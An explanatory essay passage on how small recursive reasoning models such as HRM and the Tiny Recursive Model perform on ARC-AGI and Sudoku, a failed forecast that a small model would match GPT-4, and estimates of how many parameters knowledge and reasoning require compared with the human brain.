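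It got 40.3 percent of the puzzles right. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, got 34.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 got 21.2 percent. The average worker on an online job site solved 77 percent of the public test puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. The survey also reports that AI systems have since approached human scores on ARC-AGI-1, mainly by using more computation on each puzzle.

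HRM's Sudoku accuracy depends heavily on the number of training puzzles. The paper's summary mentions nearly perfect performance and training sets of only 1,000 examples, but the nearly perfect scores came from experiments with 3.8 million puzzles. When trained on 1,000, HRM solved 55 percent of a difficult test set.

### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that nobody outside the organization could have trained on. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

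The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. Replacing the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. Refining the answer repeatedly mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the original score. Most of the benefit came from refining answers during training, since a network trained that way did well even when it had to answer in a single pass.

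ARC Prize also found that training HRM on some puzzles did little to help it solve others. Wang and colleagues had trained it on 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test, for which it saw the example grids but not the answers. When ARC Prize trained it on only those 400, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent when trained on all 960.

When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and the puzzle's label, not the examples, so it must already have learned during training which rule the label stands for. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle added after training. A reader who had gone through the code noticed this too in the discussion of *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, and found the result less impressive because HRM had trained on the examples from the harder test puzzles instead of generalizing from easier ones.

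### Even smaller puzzle-solvers

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, suspected that HRM was more complicated than necessary and built the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with two layers. The model stores the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

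The Tiny Recursive Model did better when it was smaller. After training on 1,000 puzzles, a version with about 5 million parameters solved 87 percent of the difficult Sudoku set. A version with twice as many layers, and fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, solved 80 percent. With so few examples, a larger network can more easily memorize them instead of learning a method. The biggest improvement came from changing how the network learned. The model solved only 57 percent when, like HRM, it adjusted its weights using only the last steps of its calculation.

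The Tiny Recursive Model depends on labels in the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the model solved no puzzles without the correct label, and that voting over many altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points to its score. CompressARC, an even smaller system with 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on each puzzle. It solved 20 to 34 percent of puzzles, depending on the set.

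### Why a puzzle-solver does not bound general reasoning

HRM shows that 27 million parameters are enough to solve about a third of a certain kind of grid puzzle, but not that they are enough for other kinds of reasoning. One participant in the 2025 exchange compared it with AlphaZero, a program with perhaps 23 million parameters that learned to play Go better than any person. Nobody concluded from AlphaZero that 23 million parameters are enough for general intelligence. AlphaZero also used a standard type of network, so HRM's small size is not evidence of an unusually efficient design.

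Success at one kind of problem doesn't establish how many parameters general reasoning needs. The Logic Theorist proved theorems with no trained parameters, but a general reasoner also has to understand new problems, decide which methods apply and notice when they fail.

A reasonable defence of the small networks is that they do all their important task-specific training at test time, as ARC Prize pointed out in its review of the 2025 competition. If we count the training procedure as part of the reasoner, then the reasoner takes an unfamiliar puzzle, learns a rule from two or three examples, and applies it. That is closer to reasoning than recalling a memorized answer is.

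But people built a lot of useful knowledge into the procedure, such as the fact that a question and its answer are both grids, and that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves its rule essentially the same. A person has to learn such things or be born knowing them, and presumably some of the brain's synapses store them. Nobody has shown that the procedure could learn to plan an experiment from two examples.

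A network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that these networks run the same weights many times, and that solving many altered versions of each ARC puzzle adds more computation. ARC Prize needed more than nine hours to train HRM and run it on 100 puzzles. Reusing weights does save parameters, but it is not yet known whether it works for more than puzzles.

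### The forecast of a small successor to GPT-4

Testingthewaters gave a 75 percent chance that, before 1 February 2026, a new model from the same line of research as HRM would match GPT-4's language ability with at most a tenth of the parameters. The forecast also required that the model not depend on an existing language model, either by adapting one or by learning from its outputs.

The size condition was easy to meet. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a model with just under 180 billion would qualify, and one commenter thought that ordinary open models of about 70 billion were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The difficult part was matching GPT-4 with a new kind of network. The prediction market *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* required a model based mainly on HRM, with fewer than 100 billion parameters, that beat GPT-4 on at least half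 of their shared tests. By October 2025 traders put the chance of such a release at 9 percent.

Testingthewaters became less confident after ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, but still thought the line of research could succeed. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast false on 2 January 2026, a month before the deadline. No such model appeared in the remaining month.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced a language version, the 1-billion-parameter HRM-Text, on 18 May. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *HRM-Text* that they trained it in 46 hours for about $1,500. The table compares its scores with those OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023.

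| Test | What it involves | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | School science questions | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out which person or thing a sentence refers to | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 84.5 | 92.0 |
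| DROP | Reading a passage and calculating from it | 82.2 | 80.9 |

HRM-Text beat GPT-4 on one of the six, so it would have failed the market's test even if it had come out in time. It also does not learn continuously, the feature that had most worried Testingthewaters. It was trained partly on synthetic answers of the kind larger language models write, which arguably breaks the condition against depending on an existing model. Still, it had perhaps 1,800 times fewer parameters than GPT-4 and came within eight points of it on arithmetic problems.

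### How much a billion parameters can store

HRM-Text's results suggest that small size limits a model's knowledge more than its reasoning ability. To check whether this is plausible, we need to know how much information a parameter can store.

Researchers have measured how much information networks can store by training them on invented data, which the networks could not have learned elsewhere or guessed. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used made-up biographies and found that a well-trained network stores about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Reaching that level required training on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the network stored only about 1 bit per parameter. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which have no patterns, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

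At 2 to 4 bits each, 1 billion parameters can hold 250 to 500 megabytes. That is the plain text of a few hundred books, or a few thousand if the network compresses the text well. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters could store all the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks together.

Whether a billion parameters could hold what a person knows depends on which estimate of human memory is right. They could hold two to four times the billion bits that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, but Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes is 200 to 400 times what they could hold.

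By the same measure, HRM's 27 million parameters can store 7 to 14 megabytes, less than the 54 megabytes that the sceptical commenter allowed. That is far too little for broad knowledge of the world, but it could be enough for a language if the estimate that an adult's entire knowledge of a language takes up 1.6 megabytes is about right. Storage alone therefore doesn't rule out a very small model that speaks fluently but knows few facts, though there may be no training method that could produce one.

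### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Nobody has measured how many bits reasoning itself takes up. The rules of logic fit on a page, but a good mathematician also has a sense of which step to try next, and that sense may take up far more space than the rules.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a version of HRM-Text with 0.6 billion parameters in the same way as the larger one. The smaller version scored about 6 points lower on both arithmetic word problems and MATH, a set of school competition problems. It scored 13 points lower on HellaSwag, which depends on knowing how everyday situations usually develop. This fits the idea that knowledge requires more parameters than reasoning does. However, scores on different tests are hard to compare, and the gap was only 6 points on WinoGrande, which also draws on everyday knowledge.

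The researchers suggest building a compact reasoning network that looks up facts in an external store. Such a network could be much smaller than one that has to store every fact itself, but it must still contain enough knowledge to identify which fact it needs. For example, a person who has never heard of prime numbers gets little help from a library of theorems about them.

### How small a general reasoner can be

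HRM-Text, which has a billion parameters, scored 56 percent on MATH. When the test was created in 2021, a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90. Solving these problems takes several steps, so by this measure a billion parameters are enough for some higher reasoning. That would put the upper limit at 10⁹, one hundred-thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain.

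There is good reason to be cautious about this figure, because HRM-Text trained on some 25 million documents of mathematics and reasoning, many of them worked problems like those in the test, while the student had seen perhaps a few thousand. With that much practice, a model can learn a method for each common type of problem and may fail on problems of any other type. HRM-Text's developers checked for exact overlap between the training data and the tests and found little effect, but their check could not detect problems that were merely similar.

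HRM-Text's training also contributed more to its success than its unusual design did. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same material in the usual way, scored 48 percent on the arithmetic problems. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each whole question at once, raised the score to 75 percent. Switching to HRM's design added another 9 points. HRM-Text passes each token through its weights about four times, so it uses roughly as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters.

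More evidence about small models comes from distillation, which means training a small network on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions written by its R1 model, to train several smaller models. The table shows their scores on a sample of MATH and on AIME, a much harder American competition.

| Model | Parameters | MATH sample | AIME 2024 |
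|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 97 percent | 80 percent |
| Student | 32 billion | 94 percent | 73 percent |
| Student | 7 billion | 93 percent | 56 percent |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 84 percent | 29 percent |

The smallest student has about 1/450 as many parameters as the teacher. It lost 13 points on the easier problems but 51 on the harder ones. At least with these methods, the minimum size for reasoning therefore seems to depend on how hard the reasoning is, so a bound from school mathematics may not apply to research.

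The teacher's help also mattered. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason by trial and error, without a teacher, and it scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 73 percent for the student of the same size. A network can need fewer parameters to use a skill than to discover it, just as a person can learn long division without being able to invent it. A distilled model therefore shows only that its size is enough to use the skill.

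Small models also gain from working longer on each answer. DeepSeek's students write out long chains of steps before they answer, which lets them keep intermediate results and gives them more chances to catch mistakes. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared a small model that spent extra computing on each question with a model about 14 times larger. With the same total computing, the small model could do better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. The larger model did better on the hardest problems.

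Gwern adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that engineers can often shrink a trained network by orders of magnitude, and that a small network can match a large one if it trains for long enough. The size of today's models is therefore a poor guide to the minimum size. Companies choose a size that is economical to train and run, so even trillion-parameter models may be much larger than their reasoning requires.

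### Hinton's inference about learning algorithms

Artificial networks appear to store more knowledge than people do, with far fewer connections. Hinton suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 may therefore have "a much better learning algorithm than us". This was a change of mind, because he had expected for decades that making networks more like the brain would improve them.

The storage figures support the first part of his reasoning. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can hold 250 to 500 gigabytes. If a person's useful memory is at most 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes estimates, the brain stores no more than 0.008 bits per synapse. The model could then store 250 to 500 times as much per connection.

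The usual objection is that the model has had far more to learn from than a person. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, it could have stored at most 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. A person who remembers a billion bits after hearing 200 million tokens has kept about 5 bits per token, although some of those memories come from sight and touch. By this measure the brain is better at learning from little experience, though backpropagation may be better at fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections.

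The brain's low storage per synapse might not be a weakness of its algorithm. A person lives for 2 or 3 billion seconds and has 100 trillion synapses, a comparison Hinton has often made. That is tens of thousands of synapses for every second of experience, so the brain has little need to pack information tightly. Engineers are in the opposite position, because they have plenty of text and every extra parameter adds to their costs.

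Gwern is less impressed by human learning. When researchers give networks and animals the same limited experience, the networks seem to do about as well as the animals. Gwern cites experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer. But such comparisons cover narrow skills, and we can't learn much from chicks about how people learn to reason.

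If artificial networks can store knowledge hundreds of times more densely than the brain does, as Hinton suggests, a machine does not need 10¹⁴ parameters to know what a person knows. But the brain's extra synapses may be what lets it learn from so little data. Byrnes grants that this account "hangs together" and is popular among people who work on language models, since it would explain both why people learn from less data and why machines still lack some human abilities. He rejects it because the brain differs from a huge language model in too many other ways. For example, the brain keeps learning throughout life, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.
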